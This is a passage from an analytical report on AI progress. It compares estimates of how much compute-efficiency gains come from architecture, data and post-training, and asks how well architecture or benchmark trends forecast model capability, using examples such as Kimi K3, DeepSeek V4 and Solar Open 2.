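Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Supplies the non-linear step in the feed-forward network | Small |
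| Positional encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Small |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how far each training step moves the weights | Negligible |
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Larger, but under 2 |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into changes to the weights | Larger, but under 2 |

All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so multiplying figures from different papers is likely to overestimate the total.

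The researchers then included published estimates for three changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76. Ho and colleagues' total is about 290 times that.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain may come from changes that help more at larger scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and compared how fast loss fell as compute grew.

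The transformers improved faster than the LSTMs as compute increased. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the assumed minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The researchers also built a "retro" transformer by reversing four of the later improvements. Its loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so those improvements appear to save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

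Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

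The Chinchilla change affected how compute is allocated and did not alter the architecture, so architecture accounts for between 72% and 84% of this total, depending on how much of the last 12% is architectural. The total excludes datasets and tokenizers because the researchers judged the published estimates too uncertain. Including those estimates (3 for datasets and 1.68 for tokenizers) raises the total to about 17,000 and lowers the LSTM-to-transformer share to 60%.

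These percentages depend on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs in the first version of the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude below the level of interest. Over that range, small errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose, hypothetically, that a design has a gain of 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOP it is 5 × 2⁶ = 320. If it grows 1.8-fold or 2.2-fold instead, the result is 170 or 567. Gundlach and colleagues' own total fell from 6,930 to 3,360 between versions of the paper. Their ranking is more robust than their total, since the transformer and Chinchilla still made up most of the gain when they changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

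The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, and the researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

Even if the result is right, it provides little information about current designs. Gundlach and colleagues show this by changing the baseline. Transformers with mixtures of experts, trained with ever more compute, appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, but their gain over ordinary dense transformers stays at about 2x, so its growth rate is zero. All the leading models since 2022 whose designs are known build on the transformer. Anyone tracking those models needs the comparison with dense transformers, because the gain over LSTMs keeps rising with compute even if nobody invents anything.

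### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured every design on the same text, so their experiments could not detect the benefit of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the design and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published method of building and training a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with Ai2's OLMo 2. They also chose one public dataset per year, from OpenWebText, which holds about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained models on combinations of these methods and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

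At the largest budget, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better model recipes gave 3.7×. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The recipes include optimizers and learning-rate schedules, so architecture alone probably contributed less than 3.7×.

The two gains overlap. Patel and Han estimate a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) gives 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they combined their changes.

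The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test could have ranked the two datasets differently.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Some of the most important design changes made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing instability, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of that benefit. Small models may also benefit more from careful data filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Both effects would make data look more important in this experiment than it is at the frontier.

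Beren Millidge had made a similar case from the history of the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while noting that large developers had recently begun to adopt bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention. Epoch AI finds the argument for data persuasive because architecture alone can't easily explain rapid progress. Its best guess is that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, efficiency would have improved nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks are fairly similar.

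Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, can explain part of the difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a developer without a strong model to copy would not get the same saving. Distillation can't explain the whole difference, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

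The results of the two experiments are more similar than their headline findings suggest. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the transformer was already in use, so their period excludes the largest architectural gain. For the years after 2017, both experiments find that changes to models brought a single-digit gain at the scales tested. Neither could detect the benefit of a recent design that helps only in very large models.

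### What falling prices include

The price of using AI has fallen faster than training efficiency has improved in most estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell most slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

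Better chips explain a small part of this. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016. That is a 1.5-fold improvement a year over roughly nine years, which leaves a factor of nearly 9 for everything else. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that better training lets small models match older large ones, often through distillation. Competition also lowers prices, because a company can charge extra only until a rival reaches the same level.

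*The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier paper led by Gundlach, found that the cost of running a model fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It used open models to reduce the effect of competition, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining decline of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. That is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold, but largely by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the 2.7-fold figure concerns the cost of training a model, while the 3-fold figure concerns the cost of running it, and attributes most of the 3-fold decline to distillation.

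*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a different method and found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimated that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. One likely reason is that Zhu followed prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest option. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens per task. Removing benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points but barely changed the ranking of the models.

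| Estimate | What improves | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a benchmark score, small models | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss, compared with LSTMs | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss | 2.7-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Training compute for a given capability, with post-training | 10-fold |
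| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a benchmark score | 13-fold |

Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* fits a separate trend in training compute at each level of capability, and the median of these trends is 16-fold a year. The 60 in the title is roughly the mean, which is raised by a few very steep trends. None of these figures isolates architecture, so a monitor can't treat a fall in price as a sign of a new design.

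### What a 2.5-fold gain is worth

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. Developers rarely quantify the change from one large model to the next. The gain covers training and data as well as architecture, and Moonshot also changed the optimizer, which now adjusts each attention head separately. Moonshot's launch post does not divide the gain among these changes or state how much compute the comparison used, which matters if the gain depends on scale.

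To judge the size of this gain, a monitor can ask how long ordinary growth in compute would take to deliver the same benefit. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the answer in months is:

12 × ln 2.5 / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Leading companies now disclose too little to update this estimate reliably, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists related figures from November 2026. These figures are only proxies for training compute, because spending on compute also covers running models for customers.

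| Measure of growth | Growth per year | Time to match a 2.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models (2024 estimate) | 4.1-fold | 7.8 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 7.9 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 10.0 months |
| Total compute capacity, from chip sales | 2.6-fold | 11.5 months |

A one-off 2.5-fold gain thus equals between eight months and a year of growth in compute. Its relative importance then shrinks as compute keeps growing. After three years at 4.1-fold a year, compute has grown 69-fold, and the gain raises the growth in effective compute to 172-fold. If Moonshot could repeat the improvement every year, efficiency would multiply effective compute by 16 over the same period, accounting for about two fifths of the total growth in orders of magnitude.

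Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a year before K3, so the claimed 2.5-fold gain is close to Ho and colleagues' historical rate of 2.7-fold a year. It doesn't suggest that K3's new architecture made progress unusually fast. If architecture produced half of the gain on a log scale, it would have contributed a factor of √2.5 ≈ 1.6, or about four months of growth at 4.1-fold a year. With the split that Patel and Han found, the whole model recipe would account for less than three months of that growth. Neither split comes from Moonshot, and K3's design changed more than most of those in Patel and Han's sample.

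Moonshot also made the model bigger. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 used 32.6 billion parameters per token. K3 uses 104 billion. Trained on the same number of tokens, K3 would need about 3.2 times as much compute, so size alone could have contributed more than all the improvements in efficiency.

### What small tests can miss

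If gains depend on scale, a small test can underrate or overrate a design. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small sizes, so an early comparison using little compute could have wrongly favoured LSTMs. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good in small models disappoint in large ones.

In multimodal experiments, Chen and colleagues' encoder-free models were less efficient at every budget tested, but the gap narrowed as the budget grew. The advantage of Shukor and colleagues' mixtures of experts shrank as the models grew. Someone monitoring progress would miss both trends by recording only one number for each design.

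A design's gain is therefore worth recording at several compute budgets, along with the baseline. A gain that rises from 1.1 to 1.3 to 1.5 over three budgets deserves more attention than a steady 1.5, although the rise may not continue. A developer's use of a design in its largest model is further evidence, since large developers can run tests that outsiders can't afford. The evidence is weaker if the developer chose the design mainly to make the model cheaper to run.

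Scale-dependence also affects who benefits from a published design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold from a decade of better hardware. Developers with the largest budgets gained thousands-fold. By the same reasoning, a chip shortage or a legal limit on training compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, because developers could not reach the scale at which some designs help. Improvements in data might be less affected. Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do.

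### The gap for multimodal models

The studies that separate the sources of training progress cover text. Older work on images covers classifiers, which label pictures but don't answer questions about them or generate them. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months and that algorithms explained 25% to 70% of the gains, which is a wide range.

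A similar history of multimodal models would need a common measure, which is hard to find. Loss on discrete image tokens and error in removing noise are different quantities, so researchers can't compare them directly. Scores on questions about images avoid this problem but don't cover image generation. Researchers would also have to count the compute that went into pretrained encoders and language models, or models like LLaVA would appear far more efficient than they are. Patel and Han applied their method only to text, but it could work here if researchers trained every model design on every image dataset, using designs and datasets from different years.

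Even a complete set of such experiments would not measure the effect of architectural changes that let a model handle a new kind of input or output. The compute efficiency gain can be calculated only when both designs can reach the same result, and no amount of training lets a text-only model transcribe a recording. The gain is therefore undefined on tasks that need the new input or output, and the accounts of progress in this chapter do not include it.

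## Can architecture alone forecast what a system will be able to do?

Architecture alone is a poor predictor of ability. Moonshot raised its Kimi K2 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about ten points while keeping the same language network, and developers with quite different designs have reached scores within two or three points of each other. The design determines which inputs and outputs are possible, but how well the model performs depends mostly on what the developer does with it. Trends in measured ability have been better predictors, although they did not predict a large acceleration in 2024.

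### The same design, different ability

The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, 25 days later. It made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gain equals almost six months of frontier progress and came with no change to the architecture.

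Moonshot's Kimi K2 series shows the same effect over a longer period. The language network stayed at about one trillion parameters, with 32 billion active.

| Model | Release | Main change | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | First version | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Training for long reasoning | 146.1 | 143.6–147.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Image encoder and 15 trillion more tokens | 148.2 | 146.7–149.4 |
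| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Further training | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | June 2026 | Further training for programming | 150.5 | 149.0–152.0 |

Only the step to K2.5 involved a new component. K2.7 Code has the same architecture as K2.6, according to LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI models and repeats Moonshot's own figures. Its score rose from 50.9 to 62.0 on Kimi Code Bench v2, from 48.3 to 53.6 on Program Bench and from 26.7 to 35.1 on MLS-Bench-Lite, and it used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens. Moonshot had improved one kind of ability, but the improvement could not be detected from the architecture or from the model's ECI, a general index, which did not rise.

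Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have almost the same number of total and active parameters, take in images the same way and answer in text. Yet Llama 4 Maverick scores 133.0 and the hosted version of Qwen3.5 scores 147.2, a difference equal to a full year of frontier progress. Alibaba released its model ten months after Meta's. Qwen3.5 uses hybrid attention and Llama 4 Maverick does not, but a monitor who recorded only size, experts and how the models take in images would have put them in the same category.

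### Different designs, similar ability

By mid-2026, Chinese developers had split over whether their main models should handle images. Cheng reports in *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* that Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance built vision in, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent's Hunyuan team kept their latest general-purpose models mainly text-based. Epoch AI has scores for four of these six developers.

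| Model | Vision | Release (2026) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Built in | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | Built in | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Text-based | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Text-based | 31 July | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Text-based | 16 June | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

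The models with vision are ahead, but the intervals for DeepSeek's two models overlap with both of theirs. The difference is even less informative because the models with vision are also very large. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and Qwen 3.8 Max uses 95 billion, compared with 13 billion for V4 Flash.

For V4 Flash, DeepSeek kept the architecture and size of the preview version and concentrated on post-training, as Cheng describes. The resulting model scores three points below Kimi K3, which has ten times as many parameters, and five points above the April preview of DeepSeek's own V4 Pro, which has more than five times as many.

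"Similar ability" here means similar ability on text. A model that cannot take in images has no results on tests that require them, so its ECI is calculated only from tests it can take. On a task that starts from a photograph, V4 Flash would need another program to describe the picture first.

### The dispute over built-in vision

Developers who favour built-in vision mainly want it for agents that check their own work. An agent coding a website can look at the finished page, notice that a button covers the text and fix the code. Puter, which makes a development platform for browsers, put five visual errors into a website and gave Kimi K3 screenshots of the intended and actual pages. K3 found all five and reported no false ones.

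A text-based model can reason about a picture if text-recognition software or a small vision model first turns it into words, labels or coordinates. An AI researcher quoted by Cheng objects that this leaves a "blind" main model dependent on a smaller helper, and that a direct connection carries more information. The helper's description also has to be selective, perhaps before anyone knows which details matter. In training, a model with vision can generate a page, look at it and learn from the result in one run of reinforcement learning, whereas a text-based model learns only from the helper's description.

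Developers on the other side object mostly to the cost and the timing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that effective training does not require multimodality, but that developers will have to add it eventually. Images take up model capacity that text, code and mathematics also need, so a developer needs a larger model or more data to maintain performance on both. High-resolution images also use many tokens. For reading a few fields from a form, text recognition is cheaper than a general-purpose model that repeatedly processes the whole image. Meanwhile, post-training continues to bring quick gains in programming, which several of Cheng's sources say a model must do well to enter the market.

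The evidence that training on images harms text ability is mixed. In Moonshot's own tests for Kimi K2.5, text performance dropped when images were added in the middle or late stages of training, then gradually recovered. But Wu and colleagues found almost no difference in plain-text loss between models trained with and without real images. Their models were small and only read images, so the result does not rule out a conflict in larger systems. It does suggest that a developer can avoid much of the harm with a good training schedule, which leaves cost as the stronger objection.

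Commercial judgement also affects the choice. One industry source told Cheng's publication that a few people, "or simply the boss", may decide a model's size and selling points. Sources also expect the next models from Z.ai and Hunyuan to move towards built-in vision. If they do, a monitor should expect those models to gain abilities with images, but the change gives little reason to expect a jump in programming or mathematics.

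Kimi K3's results are uneven. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,679 in a ranking based on people's preferences between websites, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, it solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. Vision may well have helped with the websites, since people judged how the pages looked, but nobody has tested a version of K3 without vision.

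### Was Kimi K3 above the trend?

Kimi K3 combined several new designs, which makes it a good case for checking whether new designs produce sudden jumps in ability. A preliminary, unofficial calculation in July 2026 put its score exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Later data from Epoch AI raised the score to 157.3, between Opus 4.7 (155.9) and Opus 4.8 (157.7).

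Whether K3's score is still on the trend depends on where the trend line starts. In Epoch AI's data, 16 models set a new Chinese record between November 2023 and May 2026. A straight line fitted to all 16 gives 155.5 for K3's release date, which is within K3's 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. A line fitted only to the 11 records from DeepSeek-R1 onwards rises more slowly and gives 153.2, which is below the interval. K3 reached its score about five months earlier than this second line would predict.

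Even if K3 was early, the cause could be its size. K3 is about three times as large as Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot also changed the training data and methods. Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, came within a point of K3's score two weeks later. This fits size as the cause, although Alibaba may have used attention similar to K3's, as it did in Qwen3.5. Nobody has published the model needed for a clean test, which would have K2's design and K3's size and be trained on K3's data.

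### A rise from 3.4 to 86.8

Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, is a more extreme case of changes that outsiders can't separate. Upstage tests its models on Ko-GDPval, its own benchmark of 170 Korean office tasks from 58 occupations. In a typical task, the model receives a set of files and must produce a finished report or spreadsheet. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) lists a score of 3.4 for the previous model and 86.8 for the new one.

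| | Solar Open 1 | Solar Open 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active) | 102 billion (12 billion) | 250 billion (15 billion) |
| Selectable experts per layer | 128 | 320 |
| Attention | Full in all 48 layers | Full in 12 layers, linear in 36 |
| Longest input | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Ko-GDPval (office work) | 3.4 | 86.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 15.4 | 70.4 |
| KMMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 64.0 | 78.4 |
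| CLIcK (Korean language and culture) | 78.9 | 90.7 |
| HAE-RAE (Korean language and culture) | 73.3 | 73.8 |

Upstage also filtered 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion for the main stage of training. In post-training, it built a system that generates office tasks from public data, trained 12 specialist models on different kinds of work, and then trained the final model to imitate all 12.

The pattern of gains points towards post-training. The two largest gains were in office work and software repairs, which require the model to use tools and work on files, and Upstage had trained it directly on such tasks. Gains on the two tests of Korean language and culture were much smaller, at about 12 points on CLIcK and half a point on HAE-RAE. A more general improvement in the network should have raised scores more evenly. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because the longer context could also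 matter more for office work than for short questions. Upstage credits its results in Korean to its tokenizer, its Korean data and the office training. The tokenizer may help explain the lead over foreign models, but it can't explain the rise from 3.4, because Solar Open 1 used the same one.

Upstage would have to train 16 models, one for each combination of old and new size, architecture, data and post-training, to separate the effects of these four factors completely. It ran smaller comparisons instead, and none of them measured performance on office work.

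### What comes between design and ability

The same few steps lie between every architecture and the performance that users see.

- Training compute determines how much a given design learns, but developers get very different results from the same amount. Epoch AI estimates that seven open models from 2025 each used between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their scores ranged from 140.8 to 146.5, and the model with the most compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had the lowest score.
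- Data can change specific abilities at the same compute. Upstage trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from its old data mixture and again on 300 billion from the new one. The new mixture raised average scores on English programming tests by about 22 percentage points and on Korean mathematics by 20.
- Post-training turns a network that predicts text into one that solves problems or works as an agent. This is the step that separates R1 from V3 and the finished V4 Flash from its preview.
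- Computing time at use lets a model write out more reasoning before it answers. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one day. The version trained to reason at length scores 144.8 and the one that answers directly scores 139.0.
- Tools let a model do things its network can't do directly. The office tasks in Ko-GDPval, for example, require software that opens and writes spreadsheets.

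These steps also interact. Extra computing time helps most if post-training has taught the model to use it, and a long context helps an agent only if its training included long tasks. A monitor therefore can't give each step a fixed number of points and add them to a score for the architecture.

### From loss to task performance

Researchers can often predict loss well, but loss does not reliably predict how well a model performs tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho, for example, found a clean linear relationship between the two in only 39% of cases.

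Upstage's test of its new architecture shows how far the two measures can diverge. The company trained two models with 10 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the architecture. In separate tests of the individual changes, linear attention combined with the removal of position information cut the tokens needed for a given loss to 82.6%. Three smaller changes saved about 3%, 1.5% and 1%. If these savings multiply, the new design needs

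0.826 × 0.97 × 0.985 × 0.99 ≈ 0.78

of the old design's tokens, a gain of about 1.3-fold. On benchmarks, the gain looked much larger:

| Measure | Tokens, old design | Tokens, new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 100% | About 78% | 1.3-fold |
| HellaSwag, 63% correct (everyday situations) | 377 billion | 210 billion | 1.8-fold |
| MMLU, 55% correct (academic subjects) | 671 billion | 210 billion | 3.2-fold |

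Each benchmark's figure comes from a single pair of runs and a single target score. A different target could give a different ratio, because scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU often stay near chance for a long time and then climb quickly. If the new design merely started this climb sooner, the gap in tokens at 55% would overstate its advantage later in training.

The length of a task also changes how loss translates into success. Suppose a task requires n correct tokens in a row, and the average loss on each is ℓ. The model then gives a probability of e^(−ℓ) to each correct token, and if the tokens are independent, the chance of getting all n right is

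success = e^(−nℓ)

Halving the loss per token from 0.02 to 0.01 has these effects:

| Tokens that must be right | Success at loss 0.02 | Success at loss 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 14% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |

The same improvement is modest on the short task, large on the medium one and too small to see on the long one. Real models can correct their mistakes, so actual tasks are less strict, but the calculation shows why no single formula can convert loss to ability. On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer does not measure.

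To forecast a capability from architecture alone, an analyst has to guess how the design affects loss at a scale nobody has tested, and then how that loss affects performance on the task.

### Forecasting from measured ability

Another way to forecast is to extrapolate from models' past performance without modeling its causes. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this because, as Epoch AI notes, models reach the top of most of them within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale.

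The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model m a capability c and each benchmark b a difficulty d and a slope a, and assumes that the model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. A model at 190 would score 98%, leaving little room for better models to score higher. Epoch AI's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the published scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models took both tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

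The formula does not include architecture, size or compute. Its scores also shift when new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 161.7 in the September data, so a monitor should only compare scores from the same version of the data.

For its September analysis, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. All 13 lie within 2.2 points of the line, but because the line was drawn to fit them, later models are a better test. The line gives a score between 165 and 166 for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports a score of 166 for that model in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

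Progress then sped up. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. That is at the upper edge of the trend line's 90% interval for that date, which runs from 164.4 to 173.9 around a central estimate of 168. Part of the gap may come from a change in the scale. By November, Epoch AI listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than in Lee's analysis. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, it would have been about 171 on the earlier scale. The rise from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to Fable 5.2's 174 is less ambiguous because both scores use the same version of the scale. That rise took about two months, and the old trend would have added only two or three points in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon reached about the same level, which makes an error in one model's score a less likely explanation.

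A forecast that is accurate for the index can still be poor for a particular task. In Lee's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Performance on practical work can also lag behind the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

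### Predicting across model families

Observational scaling laws add training compute to this approach. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. They first looked for patterns in the models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation. They then connected compute to these dimensions, and the dimensions to a harder task, in two steps:

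S = θ·log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

- S is the model's position on the underlying dimensions of ability, and C is its training compute.
- θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, turns compute into ability. Each family has its own values.
- β and α describe the task and are the same for all families. σ is the S-shaped curve that the ECI also uses.

These equations have no separate term for architecture. Its effect is included in θ and ν, along with the effects of the family's data and training methods. The equations still produced useful predictions. Using results from weaker models, the researchers predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and they found that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in fact followed a smooth curve.

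The method works best after a developer has released a model. Once Kimi K3 has scores on several standard tests, a monitor can estimate S and predict its results on others. To predict K3's results before release, the monitor would need θ and ν for a new design, and estimating them requires several models of different sizes from the same family. Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model provides one data point, which isn't enough to estimate a slope.

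A 2026 successor, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimates the highest scores developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and checks the estimates against later models. These highest scores mostly stayed stable, except in mathematical reasoning, where they kept rising. Developers have also invested heavily in post-training for mathematical reasoning, so even the better predictors go wrong when training methods change quickly.

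### Would a trend line miss a breakthrough?

Defenders of architectural monitoring can reply that forecasters who extend a trend line assume the future will resemble the past. A new architecture might break the trend, and the line would not show this in advance.

Trend lines have failed to predict breaks in the trend. In Epoch AI's data, the best models without long reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. Extending that line to June 2026 would have predicted a best score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. That 19-point error is larger than the total gain across the Kimi K2 series and K3.

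But someone tracking architectures would have missed this break too. Epoch AI observed in an earlier analysis that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek went from V3 to R1 without changing the architecture. The best early sign was a change in training, which a table of encoders, experts and attention types would not have recorded.

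The cause is not completely certain. The earlier analysis estimated the date of the break from the data as April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The newer one sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups beforehand, so it can't show whether progress sped up before reasoning models appeared. In another report, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions, but the test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

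The transformer is the best precedent for a break caused by architecture, since it improved efficiency far more than any later design. But it dates from 2017, and the ECI scores in this analysis begin in 2023, so the scores don't show what such a change would look like. They also contain only one acceleration in under four years, which is too little evidence to say how often breaks occur or what usually causes them.

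The newest designs have not yet produced a clear case of a new architecture lifting a model above the trend. GPT-6 Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth, which is among the largest known departures from the standard transformer in a leading model, and its score at release was within a point of the trend. Fable 5.2 scored further above the trend, but Anthropic has not disclosed its architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether a new design contributed.
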